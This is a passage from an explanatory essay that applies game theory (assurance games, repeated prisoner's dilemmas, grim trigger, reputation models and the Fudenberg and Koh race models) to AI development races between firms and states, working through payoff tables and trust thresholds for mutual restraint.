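The essay is right that fear of losing can't turn this assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, because the payoff from losing does not affect R or T. But that fear does raise the trust threshold. If losing is 3 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold at q = 20 percent rises from 44 to 62 percent. So Ash's worry about a rival that builds in secret is still a reason to demand more trust.

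### Whether winning is worth as much as racers suppose

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs used in the case for racing in three steps. They warn readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order, so the thresholds in this table, derived from the formula above, are only illustrations.

| Argument | T | R | P | S | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |
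| Mutual racing is more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | No level is enough |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Cooperation has further benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

Lowering P, the payoff when both states race, does not end the prisoner's dilemma, because T, the payoff from racing alone, is still higher than the payoff from mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower T only when they question the prize for winning, but they could have lowered it at the same step as P, since misaligned AI, misuse and preventive war also threaten a state that races alone.

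They doubt that any single advance would let its owner dominate everyone else. A system might dominate today's AI but not a competitor's system that is only slightly behind, so a decisive advantage may require a long lead. Long leads could be hard to get, since catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward, partly because developers can train their systems on the outputs of a competitor's. Spies can also steal a finished model. In 2025, experts generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means being able to withstand the most capable states. A state that is falling behind could also turn to sabotage or a military strike.

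The main objection is that AI might speed up AI research so much that a small lead becomes a large one within months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen. They answer that such fast progress would also make loss of control more likely, and if that happened, no state would have the advantage. This risk lowers the expected value of winning, but a government confident in its own engineers may not be convinced.

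### Four regions between racing and pausing

Roussel and colleagues combine the value of winning and the cost of disaster in one model with four variables:

- The capability gap is the leading state's advantage over the trailing state.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does.
- The cost of losing control, C, falls on both states and can exceed the value of winning.
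- Uncertainty, σ, determines how much a given lead improves a state's chance of winning.

Racing speeds a state up as much as an extra 0.15 of capability would, but if that state wins, its win carries a 15 percent risk of disaster. In one of the surveys behind that figure, 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. If both states pause, one of them still eventually wins, and does so safely, so the pause is closer to careful development than to a permanent ban.

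The next table shows the boundaries of the model's four regions, according to Roussel and colleagues' formulas. Trust determines which outcome occurs in the region where mutual racing and a mutual pause are both stable.

| Situation | Both race | Only the trailing state races | Trust decides | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
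| Equal states, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C below 0.8 | Never | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C below 0.8 | Never | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Lead of 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

A smaller winner's advantage makes losing less bad, so both states stop racing at a lower C. Greater uncertainty (σ) has the same effect because it makes speed less useful. If an equal rival pauses, a state that races raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent when σ is 0.1, but only to 68 percent when σ is 0.2. Somebody always wins in the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, so σ measures luck, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Luck also made races safer in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

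The trust needed varies widely within the trust region. In the first row, a state must be 79 percent sure of its rival's restraint when C is 2, 31 percent sure when C is 4, and 3 percent sure when C is 8. When one state has a lead of 0.2, the trust region disappears. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does once C exceeds 1.4, and the trailing state joins it once C exceeds 3.6.

The results also depend on the assumed 15 percent, which sets both the danger of racing and the speed it brings. Doubling it to 30 percent makes a mutual pause easier to sustain, because the border of the first region in the first row falls from 1.6 to 0.6. It also makes pausing against a racing rival much harder, because the border above which both states always pause rises from 8.9 to about 21.

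### Perceived payoffs and trust

States act on the payoffs they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite opinion polls, warnings from researchers, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the government AI safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows growing concern, but not whether any government's estimate of C has crossed one of the borders. Governments' estimates of W also matter. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view of the prize: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

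In these models, both states see the same danger, but one state that dismisses it is enough to prevent mutual restraint. Suppose state A sees the payoffs of the assurance game, with T = 2, while state B thinks the danger is small and sees T = 5. B races whatever A does. If A knows this, it races too, although it would have preferred mutual restraint. A would also race if it wrongly believed that B dismissed the danger.

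For this reason, Askell and colleagues recommend correcting mistaken beliefs and making shared concerns public, so that each side knows the other has them. One mistake they mention is focusing on relative gains. A state that cared only about its lead over its rival would value the outcomes of the assurance game at T = 2, R = 0, P = 0 and S = −2, so it would race whatever the rival did.

Askell and colleagues list five things that encourage cooperation: more trust, a higher R, a higher S, a lower T and a lower P. Trust and payoffs also affect each other. Suppose two firms are in the assurance game with T = 2, and each is 40 percent sure the other will restrain itself. Both race, because restraint is the better choice only when a firm is more than 50 percent sure. A new liability law then lowers T to 1, which lowers that threshold to 33 percent, so both firms now do better to restrain themselves.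 If each firm realises that the law has changed the other's choice too, its trust rises far above 40 percent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state that starts racing may convince its rival that racing is necessary or that mutual restraint is impossible. When the rival races in response, it seems to confirm the fear that started the race, even if both states would have preferred restraint at first.

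## Repeated play and the threat of a renewed race

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, each rival does better by racing, however much they trust each other. If the game is repeated, each can respond to the other's racing by racing in the next round, and that threat can make restraint worthwhile.

### The grim trigger condition

Suppose firms A and B repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, with no known last round. Both use the grim trigger strategy, so each restrains itself until the other races, then races forever. The discount factor, δ, is what one unit of payoff in the next round is worth now.

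If A keeps restraining itself, it gets R in every round, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If A races, it gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good as racing when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the example, the right side is 2/4, or 1/2. At a discount factor of 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and cheating 14, so A restrains itself. At 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so A cheats.

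The same formula covers the other two games. In deadlock, with T = 5, P = 3 and R = 1, it requires a discount factor of at least 2, which is impossible. Both firms prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so the threat of a race deters neither. In the assurance game, with T = 2, the right side is −1, so any discount factor is enough. Racing alone has a lower payoff than mutual restraint even in a single round.

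The discount factor reflects the chance of the game ending as well as impatience. If a firm values next year's payoff at 95 percent of this year's, and there is an 80 percent chance that the competition will continue until then, its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

The threat also depends on how long a firm that cheats can race before its rival responds, because that delay is the length of a round. For a firm that discounts by 10 percent a year, the discount factor per round is 0.9 if the response takes one year but 0.48 if it takes seven, which is too low for the threat to deter cheating.

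### Whether the threat is credible

A threat deters only if the firm making it would carry it out. Under grim trigger, B would do so because, once A has raced, B expects A to race in every later round. B's best response is then to race too, which earns it 1 instead of 0. James Friedman used this idea to prove a general result, which Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) restate in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. If an outcome is better for every player than some equilibrium of the one-shot game, sufficiently patient players can sustain that outcome by threatening to switch to that equilibrium.

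Tit for tat, in which each firm copies its rival's last move, can fail this test. If A races once and both firms then follow the strategy, they take turns racing alone, so B gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. At a discount factor of 0.9, this sequence is worth less to B than ignoring the offence and getting 3 in every round. B would therefore rather not punish A, and A can foresee this.

A short punishment can also deter cheating. At a discount factor of 0.9, B can respond to cheating by racing for two rounds and then returning to restraint. A gains 2 at once by cheating but loses 2 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 3.42 over the next two rounds. A short punishment is safer when firms make mistakes, because under grim trigger a single misread signal would start a permanent race.

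Talking can weaken any of these threats. After A has cheated, both firms would do better to forgive and start again, since restraint gives each 3 a round and punishment gives 1. If A expects to persuade B to forgive it, A has less to fear from cheating.

### The folk theorem

The folk theorem got its name because game theorists knew for years that repetition makes cooperation possible before anyone published a proof. Fudenberg and Maskin prove a version for two players, in which almost any pair of average payoffs can result from an equilibrium if the players are patient enough. Some pattern of play must be able to produce the payoffs, and each player must get more than it could secure against a rival trying to hurt it. In the example, a firm can always secure a payoff of 1 by racing.

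Mutual restraint meets these conditions, but so do many other patterns. A could race in one round out of four while B always restrains itself, which would give A an average of 3.5 and B an average of 2.25. The firms could also take turns racing alone, for an average of 2.5 each, though one of them would then be racing in every round. If any deviation triggers permanent racing, turn-taking needs a discount factor of only 1/4, so firms too impatient for mutual restraint could still sustain it.

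The folk theorem therefore shows that restraint is possible, but gives no reason to expect it. Rasmusen (2005) warns in the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* that calling some behaviour an equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game means little, because nearly all behaviour is. Permanent racing is always an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The next table gives the total payoffs at a discount factor of 0.9 when each firm chooses between grim trigger and permanent racing.

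| | B uses grim trigger | B always races |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses grim trigger** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| **A always races** | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

The repeated game is an assurance game. Repetition adds a safe equilibrium to the prisoner's dilemma but leaves the racing equilibrium in place, so a firm that expects its rival to race forever should still race.

The safe equilibrium requires that the game have no known last round. If there is one, both firms race in it, so they have no reason to hold back in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the firms race from the start unless they are unsure about each other. This problem remains when the ending is uncertain if both firms know a date by which the game must be over.

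### When one unsafe round can win the race

Grim trigger works because the cheat is still competing when the punishment comes. A developer that won outright would escape it.

Suppose a firm that races while its rival holds back has a chance w of winning outright in that round. The winner gets V in every later round, and the loser can do nothing about it. If both firms race, neither gets far enough ahead to win. Cheating is now worth

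T + δ(wV + (1 − w)P)/(1 − δ).

If the winner simply keeps getting the temptation payoff, so that V = T, the condition for restraint becomes

δ(1 − w) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The chance of winning, w, makes future punishment count for less, just as impatience does, because with probability w the punishment never comes. A larger prize also makes cooperation harder to sustain.

| Chance of winning in one unsafe round | Discount factor needed if V = 5 | Discount factor needed if V = 21 |
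|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 8% | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.56 | No level is enough |
| 40% | 0.83 | No level is enough |
| 50% | No level is enough | No level is enough |

Patience normally favours restraint, but a patient firm also highly values a permanent victory. As δ approaches 1, the extra payoff from the round of cheating stops mattering, and A compares R with the average payoff it can expect afterwards, wV + (1 − w)P. With V = 21 and a 20 percent chance of winning, that average is 5, compared with 3 from restraint, so no threat of renewed racing can keep a very patient A from cheating.

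The strength of this threat therefore depends on whether a single advance could let its owner dominate everyone else, which is disputed. The threat remains effective if leads are small and rivals can catch up, because w is then close to zero. But if one secret training run could decide the race, the rivals face nearly the same incentives as in the one-shot game.

### A race in which capability and danger accumulate

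An ordinary repeated game starts afresh in each round. In a real race, a developer that goes at full speed for a period pulls ahead, and may end up with a system that nobody yet knows how to make safe. Fudenberg and Koh include both effects in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the model of two firms and a rising safety threshold described at the start.

Each firm sees the other's capability. A firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns profit at the rate e^(αA₁ − βA₂), where α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers that profit. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. Racing means advancing at the top speed of 1, and pacing means advancing at g, the speed of the safety threshold.

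In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and the discount rate r is 3. The model has no fixed unit of time. If one unit is ten years, a firm that races adds 20 percentage points a year to its own profit growth and takes 10 points a year from its rival's, and both firms discount the future at 30 percent a year.

The hazard in this example rises as the leader moves further above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth the same to the firms. Here it is 0.9, or 9 percent a year.

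Suppose first that two firms at the threshold must each choose between racing forever and pacing forever, with no chance to react. The next table gives their payoffs, as multiples of initial profit per unit of time, for three constant hazards.

| Hazard | T | R | P | S | Game without reactions | Equilibria when firms can react |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 | Deadlock | Racing only |
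| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.24 | Assurance game | Pacing only |

The last column follows from Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem, which gives the two cutoffs that separate these outcomes. Permanent pacing becomes an equilibrium once the effective hazard reaches (1 − g)(α − β), the level at which firms start to prefer joint pacing to joint racing. Racing stops being an equilibrium once the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

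In the example, the cutoffs are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1, so an effective hazard of 0.9 allows both outcomes.

Both cutoffs measure the profit growth a firm gives up when it slows from top speed to g. If its rival races regardless, the firm loses (1 − g)α. If the rival slows down too, its progress does less damage to the firm's profits, so the net loss is only (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard lies between these two figures, slowing down is worthwhile if and only if the rival does too.

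### How pacing sustains itself

The firms can sustain the pacing equilibrium without making promises or even remembering who cheated. A firm that is behind always races to catch up. The firm in front may race for a while, but then lets its rival draw level. Once they are level at the threshold, both pace. If one breaks away, the other immediately races after it, so the cheat never gets T, the payoff from racing against a rival that holds back. It gets the mutual racing payoff of 0.34 instead of the 0.40 it had from pacing.

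Why racing can also persist is easiest to see from a firm with a small lead. Suppose firm A is at the threshold with a capability of 0.2, and firm B is behind with 0.1. A slows to half speed, which lets B catch up after 0.2 units of time, or two years on the scale above. What the slowdown is worth depends on what B does next:

- If both firms then pace, A's total payoff is 0.3699.
- If B keeps racing, A has to race as well, and its total payoff is 0.3396.
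- If A never slows down, it gets 0.3448.

So A gains from slowing down first only if B will respond with restraint. Against a rival that always races, slowing down alone gives A two safe years but loses it the lead, which leaves A slightly worse off. Above a hazard of 1, though, A gains from the same slowdown even if B never cooperates. Racing at every point is then no longer an equilibrium, because a firm with a small lead at the threshold would rather slow down for a while.

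### Why the threat works exactly when pacing beats racing

Fudenberg and Koh also study grim trigger in this race, where both firms pace, but if either departs from the path, both race forever. For a broad class of profit functions, they prove that permanent joint pacing from the threshold can be an equilibrium if and only if each firm prefers it to permanent joint racing at every point along the path. They assume that the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α.

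One direction of the proof holds whatever the firms threaten. A firm that races gets at least the mutual racing payoff, because its rival can at most match its speed. If that payoff is higher than the payoff from pacing, the firm leaves the agreement. In the other direction, the hazard limit makes racing the best response to a racing rival, so the threat to race is credible. Racing is also the harshest punishment available, because it holds a cheating firm to the payoff it could guarantee itself under any punishment.

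The ordinary grim trigger condition gives the same result. As rounds get shorter, δ approaches 1, and the requirement δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) reduces to R > P. Firms that see and respond to each other instantly only have to prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. If a firm can hide its progress until deployment, it gets part of the temptation payoff before the others respond, and pacing becomes harder to sustain.

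The condition has to hold for each firm separately. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, if A's progress hardly hurts B's profits, so that β is 0.1 for B, racing together is worth 0.50 to B and pacing together 0.49. B, which suffers less from competition, therefore breaks the agreement and races. A then races too, though it would still have preferred to pace.

The condition must also hold at every later date. If both firms can see that one of them will someday prefer racing, permanent pacing is not an equilibrium today.

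In Fudenberg and Koh's race, a lead raises the leader's profits and lowers its rival's but never forces the rival out, so the chance of winning outright, w, is zero. Their result therefore doesn't address the worry that one unsafe push could end the competition before anyone can respond.

### Other ways to cooperate

Strategies that respond to the whole history of the race allow more outcomes than racing and pacing, as the folk theorem would suggest, and some of these outcomes are dangerous. If the hazard is constant and between the cutoffs, and firms are patient enough that r plus the hazard is less than α, both can earn more by taking turns than by pacing. One firm races while the other waits, then they swap, and the threat of permanent racing deters either from racing out of turn. The firms are cooperating, but they keep taking risks that pacing would avoid.

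When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, no strategies can sustain permanent joint pacing in equilibrium, even those that depend on past play. If firms also discount the future heavily enough, two firms that start level at the threshold race forever in every equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh also find a limit to how dangerous an equilibrium can be when r is greater than α and safety advances at more than half of top speed. A firm can pause alone and rely on its rival's wish to stay in business, because a disaster would end the rival's profits too. This guarantees the pausing firm a minimum payoff, and no equilibrium can be so dangerous that it leaves firms with less.

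### What makes pacing easier

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience all favour pacing in the model. When safety progress is faster, firms that pace give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, they give up a fifth of their top speed instead of half, and the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. A constant hazard of 0.9 would then rule out the racing equilibrium.

That help has a limit if the danger is slight just above the threshold and grows in proportion to the distance from it. When the threshold moves fast, racing firms pull away from it slowly, so they stay where the hazard is small. For some hazards of this kind, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

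A higher hazard lowers the value of racing and leaves the value of safe pacing unchanged. Safety work that raises the threshold speed therefore favours pacing, while work that only makes it less dangerous to exceed the threshold favours racing. In the example, cutting a constant hazard from 0.9 to 0.3 would eliminate the pacing equilibrium. Firms that had been pacing at no risk would start to race, with a 26 percent chance of disaster within ten years.

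*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found a similar effect in an earlier dynamic model. Two states gain knowledge at random over time, and in each round they can wait, deploy the most capable version of a technology, or, once they know enough, deploy a weaker and safer one. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces a state's utility by its enmity, which is less than 1. In one case, one state is ahead and enmity is 0.3. If the most capable version has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster, both states deploy it at every stage. Above about 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which neither deploys anything until the trailing state catches up or one of them masters the technology. A modest safety improvement can therefore raise the total risk.

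They also find that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A hostile state that is behind but capable enough to have a chance of winning will gamble on a system it barely understands. If it catches up, it can reach the same performance with less risk. When enmity is low or the trailing state has little chance of winning, catching up makes the race more dangerous.

Stafford and colleagues leave out the threat of a renewed race. The states in their model respond only to current levels of knowledge, and a failed gamble does not change those levels, so rivals never punish a state for having taken a risk. The states wait because they expect to learn how to deploy more safely, and because they may still win if they wait.

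Patience matters less in Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs than in the ordinary grim trigger condition. When the rival responds at once, a firm has no quick gain to weigh against later punishment. If the hazard is constant, the cutoffs don't depend on the discount rate. Patience helps only when the hazard grows during a race, because patient firms care more about the greater danger later.

### Starting too late

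Firms that have already passed the safety threshold may be unable to return to pacing. Their existing systems stay dangerous during a pause, and their profits stop growing until safety catches up. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, two firms level with each other prefer to wait only if the pause would last less than 0.124 units of time, or about 15 months on the ten-year scale. If it would last longer, both prefer to race forever.

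The threat of racing deters neither firm at that point, because both want to race. They would have paced indefinitely if they had started at the threshold.

### Harm outside the firms' payoffs

Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also took losses to society into account.

This omission matters most when the hazard is low. At a hazard of 0.3, or 3 percent a year, both firms prefer racing (0.43 against 0.40), and no strategy would get them to pace forever. Everyone else would still face that 26 percent chance of disaster within ten years from the race.

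In this example, each firm would instead prefer joint pacing if it also faced liability of about four times its initial annual profit for a disaster. But the disaster would put the firm out of business before it could pay, so the law would have to collect the money, or require insurance, before the race began.

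## Trust in a rival who may never stop

The threat of a renewed race fails to restrain two firms that know which round will be the last, but only if each is certain that the other is self-interested. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows that a slight doubt about the other's self-interest can make restraint rational for most of a long game.

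### A small chance of a committed cooperator

Suppose firms A and B play 1,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that A always plays tit for tat, beginning with restraint. Otherwise A is an ordinary firm that maximises its own payoff.

An ordinary A has good reason to imitate the tit-for-tat player. If it races without provocation, it reveals that it is ordinary, and both firms race in every remaining round. A then gains 2 once and loses 2 in each later round. B also has a reason to hold back. If A is a tit-for-tat player, B gets 3 a round as long as it holds back. If A is ordinary, B loses at most 1, because it can race as soon as A does. With hundreds of rounds left, a 10 percent chance of lasting cooperation is worth far more than that possible loss.

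Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either firm races has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. By their formula, an ordinary A behaves exactly like the tit-for-tat player as long as more than 62 rounds remain. If the chance of a tit-for-tat player is 1 percent, the threshold is 602 rounds. These limits are conservative. In one of their examples, the formula allows for racing in the last ten rounds, although the firms should race only in the last one. Andreoni and Miller tested the model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and it appeared to predict behaviour well.

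Cooperation can arise even when B knows that A is ordinary, as long as A is not sure that B knows. A still imitates the tit-for-tat player in the hope of fooling B, and B pretends to be fooled because it profits from the cooperation.

Kreps and colleagues also consider doubt about payoffs, where a firm may prefer mutual restraint to exploiting its rival (R > T), as in an assurance game. If only one firm's payoffs are in doubt, both race throughout. If both firms' payoffs are in doubt, restraint until the last few rounds is an equilibrium, but so is racing from the start. This doubt has a weaker effect than a chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player, which removes the equilibrium of constant racing in a long prisoner's dilemma. A tit-for-tat player opens with restraint whatever it expects, while a firm with assurance-game payoffs holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same.

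### A reputation for toughness

By the same reasoning, a player can gain from aggression. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) studies a monopolist that faces a series of possible competitors. When one enters, the monopolist can share the market or start a price war, which is worse for both. An ordinary monopolist would share the last market, and by the unravelling argument it would share all the earlier ones too.

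If competitors see a small chance that the monopolist enjoys price wars, even a monopolist that doesn't will fight early entrants, because sharing a single market would end their suspicion. Competitors foresee this and stay out. If a competitor gains as much from sharing a market as it loses from a price war, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the monopolist enjoys price wars deters entry while more than ten markets remain.

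If a firm's rival may also be the kind that never backs down, the two play a form of chicken. Each takes losses while they fight and hopes the other will give in first. An ordinary firm eventually gives in, but two firms of the kind that never backs down fight to the end.

Whether a developer gains from looking tough depends on how its rival would respond to a developer that is sure to race. In chicken, the rival backs down because mutual racing is worse for it than restraint alone (S > P), so a developer known for never stopping gets T, the payoff for racing alone. In the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, the rival races too (P > S). The tough developer then gets P, the payoff for mutual racing, when a reputation for answering restraint with restraint could have earned it R, the payoff for mutual restraint.

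### A race in which stopping is final

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) models this kind of doubt in an AI race. Two firms advance at full speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. The hazard depends on the more advanced firm's technology and ends once both firms have stopped, but they keep earning from what they have built.

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit by 50 percent a year (α = 0.5) and its rival's progress lowers it by 25 percent a year (β = 0.25). The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows by 40 percent a year. All these rates compound continuously. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the only equilibrium outcome is that both stop after 2.3 years, when the hazard reaches 0.5.

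At that point, a firm that continued alone would raise its profit by 50 percent a year but face a hazard of the same size, so continuing is not worth the risk even if its rival has stopped. If A stops, B sees this and stops too, which ends the race. A gains more from that than from racing any further. Instant observation therefore limits how far the technology advances.

The two firms would do better to stop much earlier. When they advance together, their profits grow by only 25 percent a year, so their best joint stopping point is where the hazard reaches 0.25, after about seven months. The chance of a disaster is 12 percent by then and 53 percent by the ceiling. Neither firm stops early, because its rival would race on alone to the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could resume, the threat of resuming could support an earlier stop, but it could also carry the race past the ceiling.

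Other profit functions give a range of possible stopping points. The leading firm never stops before a monopolist would, and never passes the ceiling. In one example, the firms compete for shares of a prize that grows with their technology. If they split the prize evenly whatever they do, they stop after 1.0 year. If a lead brings a larger share, the technology can advance for anywhere from 1.9 to 3.5 years. Rivalry raises the ceiling in this example, and a higher hazard always lowers it.

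### When news of a stop arrives late

To study slower detection, Fudenberg and Koh start from a point where each firm would already stop if its rival did. In their main example the discount rate r is 0.1, the hazard λ is constant at 1, and α and β are 0.5 and 0.25, as above. With one unit as a year, disaster strikes on average after one year of racing. The payoffs, in multiples of current annual profit, are:

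- **Both race forever:** profit grows at α − β while discounting and hazard erode its value, so the payoff is 1/(r + λ − α + β) = 1/0.85, or 1.18.
- **One stops and the other never does:** the stopped firm's profit shrinks at β and the danger continues, so its payoff is 1/(r + λ + β) = 1/1.35, or 0.74.
- **Both stop:** the danger ends and profit stays constant, so the payoff is 1/r, or 10.

A firm that raced forever while its rival stayed stopped would get 1/(r + λ − α), or 1.67. The game is therefore an assurance game, with R = 10, T = 1.67, P = 1.18 and S = 0.74.

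A firm learns of its rival's stop after a random detection lag. The news rate, ω, is one divided by the average lag, so a news rate of 0.5 means an average of two years. Until the news arrives, the firm that stopped loses ground and disaster can still strike. Only a fraction of the benefit of an instant response survives the wait:

D = ω/(ω + r + λ + β) = ω/(ω + 1.35).

For an average lag of one year, D is 43 percent. If the rival will stop when it hears the news, stopping first is worth 0.74 + D × (10 − 0.74). This exceeds the 1.18 from racing if D is more than 4.7 percent, which requires a news rate above 1/15, or an average lag under 15 years. If news is slower than that, racing forever and stopping together are both equilibria. If it is faster, every equilibrium ends the race in finite time.

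At a news rate of 1/15, a stop takes 15 years on average to come to light, while the race lasts one year on average. The lag varies widely, though, and about 6 percent of stops come to light within the first year. Joint stopping is worth so much more than racing that even this small chance justifies attempting it.

Each firm would still rather stop second. With an average lag of one month, a firm's payoff is 9.60 if it stops second and 9.06 if it stops first. But each month that both race lowers each firm's payoff by about 0.6, so holding out for long is not worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, once news travels fast enough, the expected overshoot of the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the average lag.

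### Three levels of trust

So far, each firm knew that the other would respond to a stop. Now each thinks its rival is rational in this sense only with probability p, which is trust as defined at the start. With probability 1 − p, the rival never stops. Fudenberg and Koh call a rival that never stops a "crazy" type, but it could also be a sane developer that underrates the danger, since a firm that put the hazard below 0.5 would keep racing even if its rival stopped.

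Rational firms can end the race in two ways. One can stop first and hope the other follows, or both can stop on a date that each expects. A common date creates a new temptation to keep racing until news arrives that the rival has stopped. The next table gives the payoffs when the average lag is two years.

| A firm's course | Rival is rational | Rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Race while the rival races | 1.18 | 1.18 |
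| Stop first | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| Stop on the common date | 10 | 0.74 |
| Wait for news that the rival has stopped on that date | 5.45 | 1.18 |

Stopping first is worthwhile if

3.24p + 0.74(1 − p) ≥ 1.18,

or if trust is at least 17 percent. Stopping on the common date is better than waiting for news if

10p + 0.74(1 − p) ≥ 5.45p + 1.18(1 − p),

or if trust is at least 8.7 percent. These two thresholds separate three zones.

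With trust below 8.7 percent, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. Between 8.7 and 17 percent, rational firms stop immediately in one equilibrium and race forever in another. Neither would stop first, so they reach the safe outcome only if each expects the other to stop at the same time.

Above 17 percent, certain ruin is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that expected it would stop first. Rational firms may still hold out with some probability, each hoping that the other will go first. Fudenberg and Koh limit this risk using the odds of trust, p/(1 − p). The chance that two rational firms race forever is at most

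(threshold odds / actual odds)².

In the example, the threshold odds are 0.21. If trust is 50 percent, the actual odds are 1, and the chance that two rational firms both hold out forever is at most 0.21², or 4.4 percent. The 0.21 is squared because both firms must hold out. If a rational rival were more than 21 percent likely to hold out forever, the other firm would profit from stopping first and would eventually do so.

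This limit applies only when both firms really are rational. If each firm has a 50 percent chance of being rational, both are rational in one race in four. In the other three, at least one firm never stops, and disaster is certain. Even if each firm has a 90 percent chance of being rational, 19 percent of races end in disaster for this reason.

In the model, a reputation for toughness can also help or hurt a firm. A rational firm does better by stopping second (5.45) than first (3.24), so it gains if its rival expects it to hold out for a while. But if the rival concludes that the firm will never stop, the rival races too, and both get 1.18.

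### Why a 5 percent chance can be enough

If detection is instant, D is 1, and stopping first is worthwhile once trust reaches 4.7 percent, or odds of 0.049 (about 20 to 1 against a response). The firm's payoff rises from 1.18 to 10 if the rival responds, a gain of 8.82, and falls to 0.74 if it doesn't, a loss of 0.44.

With slower news, the condition becomes p × D ≥ 4.7 percent. A firm with more trust (a higher p) can therefore accept slower detection (a lower D), and vice versa. But p and D must each be at least 4.7 percent, because neither can exceed 100 percent.

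The 4.7 percent comes from the formula

rα / ((λ + β)(r + λ − α + β)),

and it depends heavily on the example. Only the ratios between the rates matter. A hazard of 1 with a discount rate of 0.1 gives the same threshold as a hazard of 10 percent a year with a discount rate of 1 percent, provided that α and β also fall to a tenth. Either way, the danger has to be ten times as large as the firms' impatience. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps detection instant.

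| Assumption | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|
| Original example | 4.7% |
| Hazard of 0.6 while racing | 13% |
| Discount rate equal to the hazard (r = 1) | 23% |
| Hazard of 0.1 remains after both stop | 10% |
| Hazard of 0.4 remains after both stop | 35% |
| Hazard above 0.5 remains after both stop | No level is enough |

The last three rows concern the assumption that stopping ends all danger. If a hazard of 0.1 remains, stopping together is worth 5 instead of 10. If more than 0.5 remains, stopping reduces the hazard by less than the 0.5 that racing adds to profit growth, so even a rational rival would not respond.

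Fudenberg and Koh discuss a version in which the hazard lasts forever at the highest level the technology has reached. Stopping then spares a firm only further increases in the hazard, so a severe but constant hazard does not slow the race. A higher hazard can even prolong the race, because firms that expect a disaster anyway have little left to protect. How well this version fits AI depends largely on whether existing systems stay dangerous after development stops, for instance because someone could steal them.

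### How faster detection can hurt

Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because the rival responds sooner. It also means that a player loses less by waiting to verify that the rival has stopped, which undermines an agreement to stop on a common date. The next table shows both effects.

| Average lag | Trust needed to stop first | Trust needed to stop together |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 30% | 6.9% |
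| 2 years | 17% | 8.7% |
| 1 year | 11% | 12% |
| 6 months | 7.9% | 18% |
| 1 month | 5.2% | 52% |
| None | 4.7% | No level is enough |

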